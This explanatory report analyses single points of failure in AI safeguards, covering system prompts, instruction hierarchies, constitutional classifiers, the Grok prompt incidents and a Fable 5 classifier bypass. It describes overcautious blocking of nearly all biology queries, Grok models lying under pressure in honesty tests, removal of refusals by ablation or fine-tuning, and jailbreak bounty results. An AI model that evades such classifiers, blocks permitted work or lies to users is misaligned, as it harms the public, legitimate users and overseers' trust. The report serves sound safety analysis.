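# Single Points of Failure in the Safeguards Around AI Models

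## What is a single point of failure in the safeguards around an AI model?

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or from helping someone else cause it. AI developers train models to refuse certain requests, give them written instructions, run separate programs that check their inputs and outputs, monitor how people use the service, and control who holds a copy of the model. The control architecture is the whole arrangement of these safeguards, including who can change each one. A single point of failure is a component whose failure or removal alone would make the whole arrangement fail.

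If a front door has two locks and both keys hang on one ring, a burglar who picks the first lock still has to get past the second, but one who steals the ring can open both. The ring is the single point of failure, and someone who inspected only the door would not find it.

The usual remedy is defense in depth, which means using several safeguards, called layers, so that safety survives the failure of some of them. The number of layers is a poor measure of protection, because protection also depends on which failures the layers share and who can cause those failures. For example, a second lock helps against a burglar who has to pick each lock, but not against one who has the key ring with both keys.

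### The single-failure criterion

Nuclear engineers turned this idea into a design rule. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, published draft rules in July 1967 and, after taking comments, adopted 55 of them as the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. The version now in force is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. The criteria define a single failure as an event that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Designers must assume such a failure happens, rather than estimate how likely it is, and show that the system still does its job. Criterion 21 applies this to the protection system, which senses accident conditions and starts the reactor's safety equipment. No single failure may cause that system to lose its protection function.

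Under the eCFR definition, several failures caused by a single occurrence count as one failure, and the plant has to survive all of them together. Stealing the key ring is therefore one failure, although it defeats two locks. When several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason, this is called a common-cause failure. To guard against it, Criterion 22 calls for diversity in how components work, as far as is practical, and Criterion 26 requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different principles. The regulators still allow some shared parts. A plant needs two physically independent circuits to bring in power from the grid, but both may run through the same switchyard.

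*Item C-13*, an entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's catalogue of safety issues, lists multiple failures that the single-failure criterion cannot be used to predict, such as identical components failing under identical conditions, one sensor serving both control and protection, and one failure causing another. When the Atomic Energy Commission adopted its rules, it was still considering what to require against industrial sabotage. The gap on sabotage is much more serious for AI. A pump fails because it wears out, but people who want harmful help from an AI model search for the weakest safeguard. Anyone assessing the safeguards therefore needs to consider both what happens if one fails and who could make it fail.

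### Weights, activations, fine-tuning and classifiers

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

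When a user sends a message, the computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a long series of steps. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each new text, while the weights stay the same from one user to the next. Researchers can measure activations and have searched them for a refusal direction, a pattern that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it answers. They can also use ablation, which means removing one component, such as a refusal direction, to see what the model does without it.

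Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a small set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on such requests paired with the responses they want. The same kind of training with different examples can make the model more likely to comply with those requests.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model used to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. It typically gives the text a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system acts. Lowering this threshold blocks more innocent requests, while raising it increases the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a safeguard lets through.

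### One harmful request through a hosted chatbot

Suppose an online shop (the operator) builds a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from the developer. A user asks the chatbot for a program that would lock a company's files and demand a ransom.

The first safeguard is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Here they might tell the model to discuss only purchases and returns. The model reads the instructions and the message together as one text. If it follows the instructions, the user gets a polite reply about returns, but the system prompt cannot force it to follow them.

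An input classifier checks the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once, each looking for a particular kind of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from answering.

If the request gets through, the next safeguard is the model's trained refusal. This is a tendency that training has left in the weights, not a separate program, and it can be stronger or weaker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) tested this using cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still let through roughly one in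 twelve of these deliberately hard cases, which other safeguards had to catch.

An output classifier checks the answer, which helps when the request looked innocent and the answer does not. Anthropic's classifiers evaluate responses either before or after delivery, but a check after delivery cannot keep the ransom program from the user who asked for it. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, says that in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, classifiers monitor the activations while the model writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on its way to the user, and a separate check blocks it or lets it resume. A second monitor uses a quick classifier to pick out conversations about cyberattacks or biology, then a model trained to reason about the safety policy to judge whether the response breaks it.

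Staff and software later review the logs. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for problems that show only in aggregate. This review may be the only safeguard that catches someone whose individual requests all look harmless.

The last safeguard is banning the account. Between July and December 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received about 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans. A ban blocks future requests but has no effect on answers the model has already given. Banned users may also return under another name, so the company tries to block fraudulent sign-ups too. If a single answer is enough to do the damage, log review and bans can deter misuse but cannot prevent that damage.

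These safeguards partly depend on one another. Anthropic adds steering instructions to the system prompt only after a classifier detects something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar dependency in GPT-6 Astra, which the company trained to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI fails to flag such a user, the model doesn't apply the stricter refusals, so one mistake weakens two layers. Nuclear regulators have a similar concern about using one sensor for two jobs.

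Agents, which are models that act through tools instead of only writing text, have more places to put a check. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists permission gates and sandboxes around the tools, and logs that make tampering evident.

### The same request on a downloaded copy

If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, there is no shop to write a system prompt, so the model has none unless the person writes one. The classifiers are separate programs on someone else's servers and are not included in the download. Some developers publish classifiers too, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. The developer receives no logs and has no account to ban. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic can screen queries to its closed models and shut down accounts, while downloaded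 models have no such filters and nobody can revoke access to them.

Of the six safeguards, only the trained refusal remains, because it is part of the weights. An unaltered copy may well decline to write the ransom program. But the person who wants the program now has the weights on their own computer and can fine-tune them. According to *Media Monitor*, researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests.

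A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can put classifiers, logs and accounts around it, but these restrain only that company's customers. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of it if its refusals are removed. The stakes also depend on how capable the downloaded model is. In October 2026, the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, but *Media Monitor* puts open models only a few months behind.

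### Who can remove which safeguard

Removing a safeguard means making it stop operating, for example by fine-tuning a model until it no longer refuses. Evading a safeguard means getting a request past it while it still operates, as a jailbreak does. The table covers only removal, so a "no" does not mean that the safeguard is hard to evade.

| Safeguard | User of a hosted chatbot | Operator who builds on the model | Holder of the weights |
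|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Yes, its own text | Yes |
| Developer's input classifier | No | No | Yes, by not running one |
| Trained refusal | No | No, unless the developer offers fine-tuning | Yes, by altering the weights |
| Developer's output classifier | No | No | Yes, by not running one |
| Developer's review of logs | No | No, but can withhold user identities | Yes, no logs reach the developer |
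| Developer's account bans | No | No | Yes, no account is needed |
| Operator's own filters and bans | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* recommends that operators add safety filters, confine users to a limited set of prompts where that suits the product, and suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. Operators can also choose to attach a user identifier to each request they pass on. Without these identifiers, the developer may see that misuse came through an operator but be unable to tell which user was responsible. It is then up to the operator to ban that user.

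People can also change columns. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model becomes a holder, whatever the developer intended.

Removing a safeguard and evading it call for different responses. A person who evades a safeguard has to do so again for the next request, while the other safeguards and the logging keep running. If the developer notices, it can repair the weakness for everyone at once, and OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure that the repairs hold. But once someone who holds the weights has removed the refusal from a copy, the developer can't repair that copy. The distinction is less clear for a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain. The safeguard still runs but gives little protection in that domain, at least until the developer finds out.

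### The removal test

A component is a single point of failure if removing it would leave nothing to prevent the harm. This can only be judged for a particular harm and a particular person. Anything that would fail along with the component must be treated as removed too, as in the nuclear rule that several failures from one occurrence count as one.

How a component fails also matters. In ordinary computing, a single point of failure is a part that stops the whole service when it breaks, but a safeguard's failure is worse when the service keeps running. If the output classifier crashes, the chatbot can either stop answering or continue unchecked, and protection is lost only if it continues. For the equivalent problem in reactors, Criterion 23 in the eCFR text says that a protection system that loses power must fail into a safe state or one that the designer has shown to be acceptable.

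On a first pass, removing any one safeguard from the shop's chatbot is not enough to let the user get the ransom program. Without the system prompt, both classifiers and the refusal remain. Without the refusal, the classifiers remain, and without the output classifier, the input classifier and the refusal remain. The downloaded copy fails the test because no other safeguard in the list backs up its refusal.

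The chatbot's good result is provisional. Each of Anthropic's classifiers targets specific kinds of harm. If no classifier covers a harm, the model's refusal may be the only safeguard that acts in time, and the hosted model is then not much better protected than the downloaded one. Anthropic also says the classifiers are Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning. A classifier from the same family as the model it monitors could share its blind spots, much as identical pumps share a design flaw, but this would need to be measured.

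Published test results often cover only part of what the removal test needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* documentation says that its figures for disallowed content describe the model alone, without the other layers of the safety stack, and that the company therefore expects lower violation rates in actual use. These figures show how well the model's refusals work without other safeguards. To learn whether refusal is a single point of failure, one would need to measure how well the other safeguards work when the model doesn't refuse.

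## How much protection does a system prompt give?

A system prompt can't force a model to obey, because the model processes it and the user's message as one text. Models give system prompts priority over users only because developers train them to. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a study of how readily models comply with users, describes this practice. When a shop's system prompt contains the instruction "discuss only returns" and a customer writes "ignore that", the model follows the shop if the training worked well. Otherwise, nothing else in the prompt mechanism stops it from following the customer.

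On a hosted service, the developer can also include system prompt text that operators can't delete. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a safety text that the company puts before every conversation, followed by the customer's instructions.

### A safety prompt after the refusals are gone

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a system prompt on models without trained refusal. They disabled refusal in the weights of several open models, then gave each model 159 harmful requests, both with its default system prompt and without any system prompt. They used a classifier to count the requests each model complied with.

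| Model with refusal disabled | Complied, default system prompt | Complied, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Meta's largest Llama-2 model, that is about 7 requests with the prompt and 100 without it. The prompt was a second layer of protection that kept working after the first had failed. But it only helps against someone who alters the weights and leaves the prompt in place, and Arditi and colleagues point out that anyone with full access to a model can easily drop it. The right-hand column gives the relevant figures for that person.

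The system prompt made little difference to Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's default prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant, while Llama-2's rules out harmful, unethical and illegal content. When the researchers gave Qwen the Llama-2 prompt, compliance fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model, which they did not consider a significant change. They also tested the 7B versions of Llama-2 and Qwen under 12 settings, from no prompt to long ethical instructions. Llama-2's compliance averaged 30.0% and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen's stayed near 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2 seems to respond more to system-level instructions in general, but the researchers could not explain why.

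These models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between the two families still matters. The same safety prompt can block most harmful requests in one model and almost none in another, so nobody can judge how much a prompt protects by reading it.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and one version of it replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In 2025, Grok's system prompt went wrong twice in two months.

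Somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. The new text directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts that for a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Grok gave conflicting explanations. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the topic, SpaceDaily reported, but it told CNBC that they had not.

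xAI reversed the change. It said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what the company promised next: to publish its system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It was not the first such case. In February an xAI co-founder had blamed a rogue employee for a prompt change that made Grok briefly censor sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

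The July failure had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code feeding the bot restored old instructions by mistake at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, while Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler".

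xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and then tested the instructions piece by piece to find the ones responsible. It blamed three. One told the bot it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to put an engaging answer ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company switched off the bot's replies on X, though users could still talk to Grok in its private tab, as KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

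Publishing the prompts after May had not exposed the problem. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. He attributed its absence to a manual publishing process, which xAI could replace with automatic updates. Outsiders therefore had to rely on xAI's own account of which instructions had been running.

### Was a line of text the only barrier?

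In both incidents, text that someone had added caused the trouble, and xAI did not report that a protective line had gone missing. By xAI's account, the added instructions overcame whatever Grok had learned in training about hateful content. Neither incident shows how Grok would have behaved with no system prompt, so the evidence does not establish that a few sentences were all that kept it from producing Nazi propaganda.

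Grok's safety training may have been weak. Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison (2025), thought it credulous to blame a prompt update, because other companies' models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism" by a small change of prompt. Even if the prompt did set Grok off, he argued, this showed a much looser approach to safety at xAI. He offered no test results, but in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published that August, xAI conceded a similar weakness involving a different kind of harm. It wrote that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crimes and had been easy to hijack with injected instructions.

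Other safeguards may have existed in July. The August card describes safety training and input filters, but the filter categories it names (biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material) would not have caught a post praising Hitler. Outsiders could not check at the time because xAI released Grok 4 that same week without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Staff provided another barrier by turning the bot off, but they did so many hours late, less than two months after xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring.

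The better-supported reading is that anyone who could change the prompt, or the code that assembled it, could change what Grok posted in public, and nothing else acted quickly enough to stop it. Control over changes to the prompt was the single point of failure for hateful posts. Somebody deliberately bypassed that control in May, and a routine update accidentally did the same in July.

xAI went on relying on prompts after July. In mid-July it fixed two more faults by editing them, including one in which Grok 4, asked for its surname, searched the web and came back with the "MechaHitler" meme. In the August card it called explicit instructions in the system prompt its "primary safeguard" against traits such as deception and political bias. It also said that putting its refusal policy in the prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, and reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of its harmful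 test requests. That result needs a correction, which the company supplied in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025): by mistake, the earlier tests had covered only the English requests.

In xAI's honesty tests, a prompt reduced lying but did not stop it. The tests use questions that pressure the model to contradict its own beliefs. xAI reported that Grok 4 Fast lied on 47% of them when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it did not. Adding a short instruction to be truthful lowered the rates to 21% and 54%, so the instruction helped much more when the model reasoned first. For Grok 4.1, xAI turned to training the model to be honest. The company said this lowered the rate of lying, but at 46% to 49% the rate was still slightly above the 43% for Grok 4, which had relied on the prompt.

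### When users contradict the system prompt

A more ordinary test for the shop's chatbot is a conflict between the operator's instructions and the customer's. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, found that models resolve such conflicts with only moderate accuracy. Some follow lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. Models can also follow their guidelines less closely as the conversation or the list of guidelines gets longer. Telling the model which instructions take priority is a simple remedy, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a benchmark on which it helped little.

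Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a structured data format or in plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. All eight open-weight models they tested could follow these instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When the instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

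A model might follow the system prompt only because it comes first. To separate the effect of position from that of authority, a control test with both instructions in the user's message measured how often the model followed the first. Moving the first instruction into the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Google's Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The move made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, probably because that model has no separate place for a system prompt, so the software pastes the text into the user's turn.

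When the user's message was written as a jailbreak, the two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while Gemma-4-31B mostly followed it. The system prompt and the user's message conflicted over format and style, chosen because a program can check the answers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether models treat safety instructions the same way, and the eight models they tested don't include the leading closed ones. Still, an operator who can't be sure that a system prompt will control format has little reason to rely on one for safety.

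### Training models to rank instructions

Developers reply that they are fixing this weakness through training. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. In OpenAI's current version, system messages outrank the application developer's instructions, which outrank the user's, which outrank text returned by tools such as a web search. The model starts with all possible answers and narrows them down one source at a time, beginning with the highest-ranked. If a lower source's instructions would leave no acceptable answer, the model ignores them. It will therefore reply in French if a user asks, but won't reveal a PIN that the system message protects.

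Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (*IH-Challenge*, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule. They used simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, so that a short program could check whether the model had obeyed. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them based on which ones worked. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing everything.

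Averaged over 16 tests, training raised the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking source from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between system and user, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between system and developer. Training also made safety prompts more effective. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe answers in 0.7% of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original model. Graders preferred the trained model's ordinary answers slightly less often.

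In the most demanding test, 127 paid people could keep refining their attacks and earned cash bounties for success. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model, with only the prompt for protection, on 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, the trained model's figure fell to 7.1%. Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack the trained one, and its success rate kept rising as its training continued.

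None of this training would have prevented the Grok incidents, because the bad instructions were in the system prompt, near the top of the ranking. It could even make such cases worse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model followed system prompts better and, as a side effect, was more vulnerable to ones that encourage misuse. In simulated tasks with prompts of that kind, Grok 4.20 broke the rules 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. Ranking instructions by source protects an operator from its users, but it doesn't protect anyone from an operator who intends harm, or from someone who runs the weights and writes the system prompt.

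## What happens when a classifier is the main barrier to misuse?

Unlike a system prompt, a classifier can block an answer even if the model doesn't refuse. For the most dangerous subjects, some developers now rely more on classifiers than on the model's training.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much each safeguard contributed at Anthropic. They tested several versions of the system on a sample of requests that outside testers had written to get weapons information out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the requests. Refusal training lowered that to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The sample was a hard test for refusal training because many testers had reworded their questions to look innocent, which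 probably also explains why the first figure is only 16%. But people with bad intentions would presumably do the same.

### Training and placing a classifier

Anthropic's method starts from a "constitution", a written list of rules that sorts content into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then writes large numbers of questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues translate and rephrase these examples, add attacks generated by another model, and mix in ordinary harmless questions. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on the labeled examples to sort new text. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases.

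The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots display their text as they write it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the classifier updates its score, which estimates whether the finished answer will be harmful. It is therefore trained to predict the label of a whole answer from only its beginning. The system stops the answer once a score passes the threshold, but it can't take back what the user has already read, so a classifier that detects harm late protects less than its accuracy suggests.

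The software around the classifier can also fail. In Anthropic's first large test, the classifier correctly flagged an answer to one tester, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through, which made it look as if the tester had broken the system completely.

### What the threshold does

The scores a classifier gives to harmful and harmless requests overlap. A medical student's question about how nerve agents affect the body might score higher than a carefully worded request from someone who wants to make one. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful request would then also block the student's question. Only a classifier with less overlap between the two groups can both miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer harmless ones.

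Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by first limiting how many harmless requests the system could block. In one collection of ordinary conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate. The researchers then searched for the pair of thresholds, one for inputs and one for outputs, that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This procedure sets no limit on the miss rate, which depends on how much blocking the company decides its customers will put up with.

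Blocking even a very small percentage of traffic matters because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten requests in every million are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 0.05% of all traffic stops 500 requests per million, and even if it catches all ten dangerous ones, the other 490 are harmless. At 0.38%, it stops 3,800. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of traffic, which would be 440,000 requests per million.

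### The first Constitutional Classifiers

That prototype was very hard to break. Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimated that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would also refuse almost half of customers' requests, and few customers would pay for such a chatbot.

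To make a practical version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, recalibrated the thresholds and greatly expanded the list of allowed content. They tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

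In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons and a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. The system held for five days. By the end, 339 people had spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four had got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have repaired them and investigated users who kept setting them off.

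Even so, the contest exposed a weakness in the 4.4% figure. It is an average over thousands of machine-written prompts, so it is little help in estimating how long a few persistent people will need to find one approach that works nearly every time.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system after further testing found more weaknesses. Because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the question that prompted it, they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both together. The combined classifier resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run.

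To reduce the compute needed, they put a simpler check in front. In the final version this is a probe, a formula that multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the final score gives the two roughly equal weight. The probe can have many false alarms because flagging an exchange only sends it to the larger classifier and doesn't trigger a refusal. The pair also did better than either alone, apparently because they tend to miss different cases.

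Testers attacked four designs, each with eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
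| One classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in extra compute is large and well supported. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% in 2025.

The ranking by robustness is less certain. The final system had one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of testing, and a second would have put it behind the other two newer designs. Pooling all three gives a more reliable comparison. Together they had eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first generation, which had 13 in 695,000.

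In the newer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the first-generation design to 0.05%. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop, but that is measured from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 study, which used different classifiers and a different sample.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the paid program also found none for the two-classifier design, but expert testers outside the program later did, using substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testers find a universal jailbreak therefore depends a good deal on who they are.

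### Claude Fable 5: release, suspension and return

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model but with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5, which came without the cybersecurity safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing critical software, and Fable 5 went to everyone else.

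Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading, because the model still had those capabilities and it was mainly the classifiers that kept the public from using them.

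The classifiers did well in testing before the launch. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks where nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order took effect at once and required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States.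 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users, including those of Mythos 5, who already had permission to do this kind of security work.

While the models were offline, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

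Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behavior in the report. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

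The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on which requests it had set the classifiers to block. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from a defender or an attacker. They also block a range of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

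Because of the margin, the classifiers also block requests that are well short of dangerous, so a jailbreak that gets only a little past them reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor group. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and from universal jailbreaks, against which a wide margin is little help.

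When a classifier blocks more than the dangerous queries as a safety margin, people with legitimate work lose the model's help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests had found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Harmless and dangerous work in biology can look alike. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic could not yet separate the two more precisely, and waiting until it could would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) quotes one observer's complaint that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that the blocking became a running joke.

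In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. With advice from outside experts, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

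Unlike changing the threshold alone, retraining need not let through more harmful requests if the new classifier is better at telling them from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research content. However, it published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can see how users benefited but not whether, or by how much, the change weakened protection.

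The cyber safeguards changed next, in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that those on the successor model, Fable 5.1, intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write an exploit, carry out a simulated attack or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to a weaker model. Two outside organizations tested these safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which leaves open whether there were less severe ones.

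Vetted professionals can apply for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for their field. With these users, vetting provides much of the protection against misuse that classifiers provide with everyone else.

### Was the classifier a single point of failure?

On one reading, the events in June show that the classifier was the main barrier to misuse. A single bypass, reported within three days of the launch, took a product offline worldwide. Refusal training didn't stop the model from answering, and reviewing the logs could at best have detected the bypass afterwards. Anthropic's main fix was another classifier, which suggests that it saw classifiers as the main protection.

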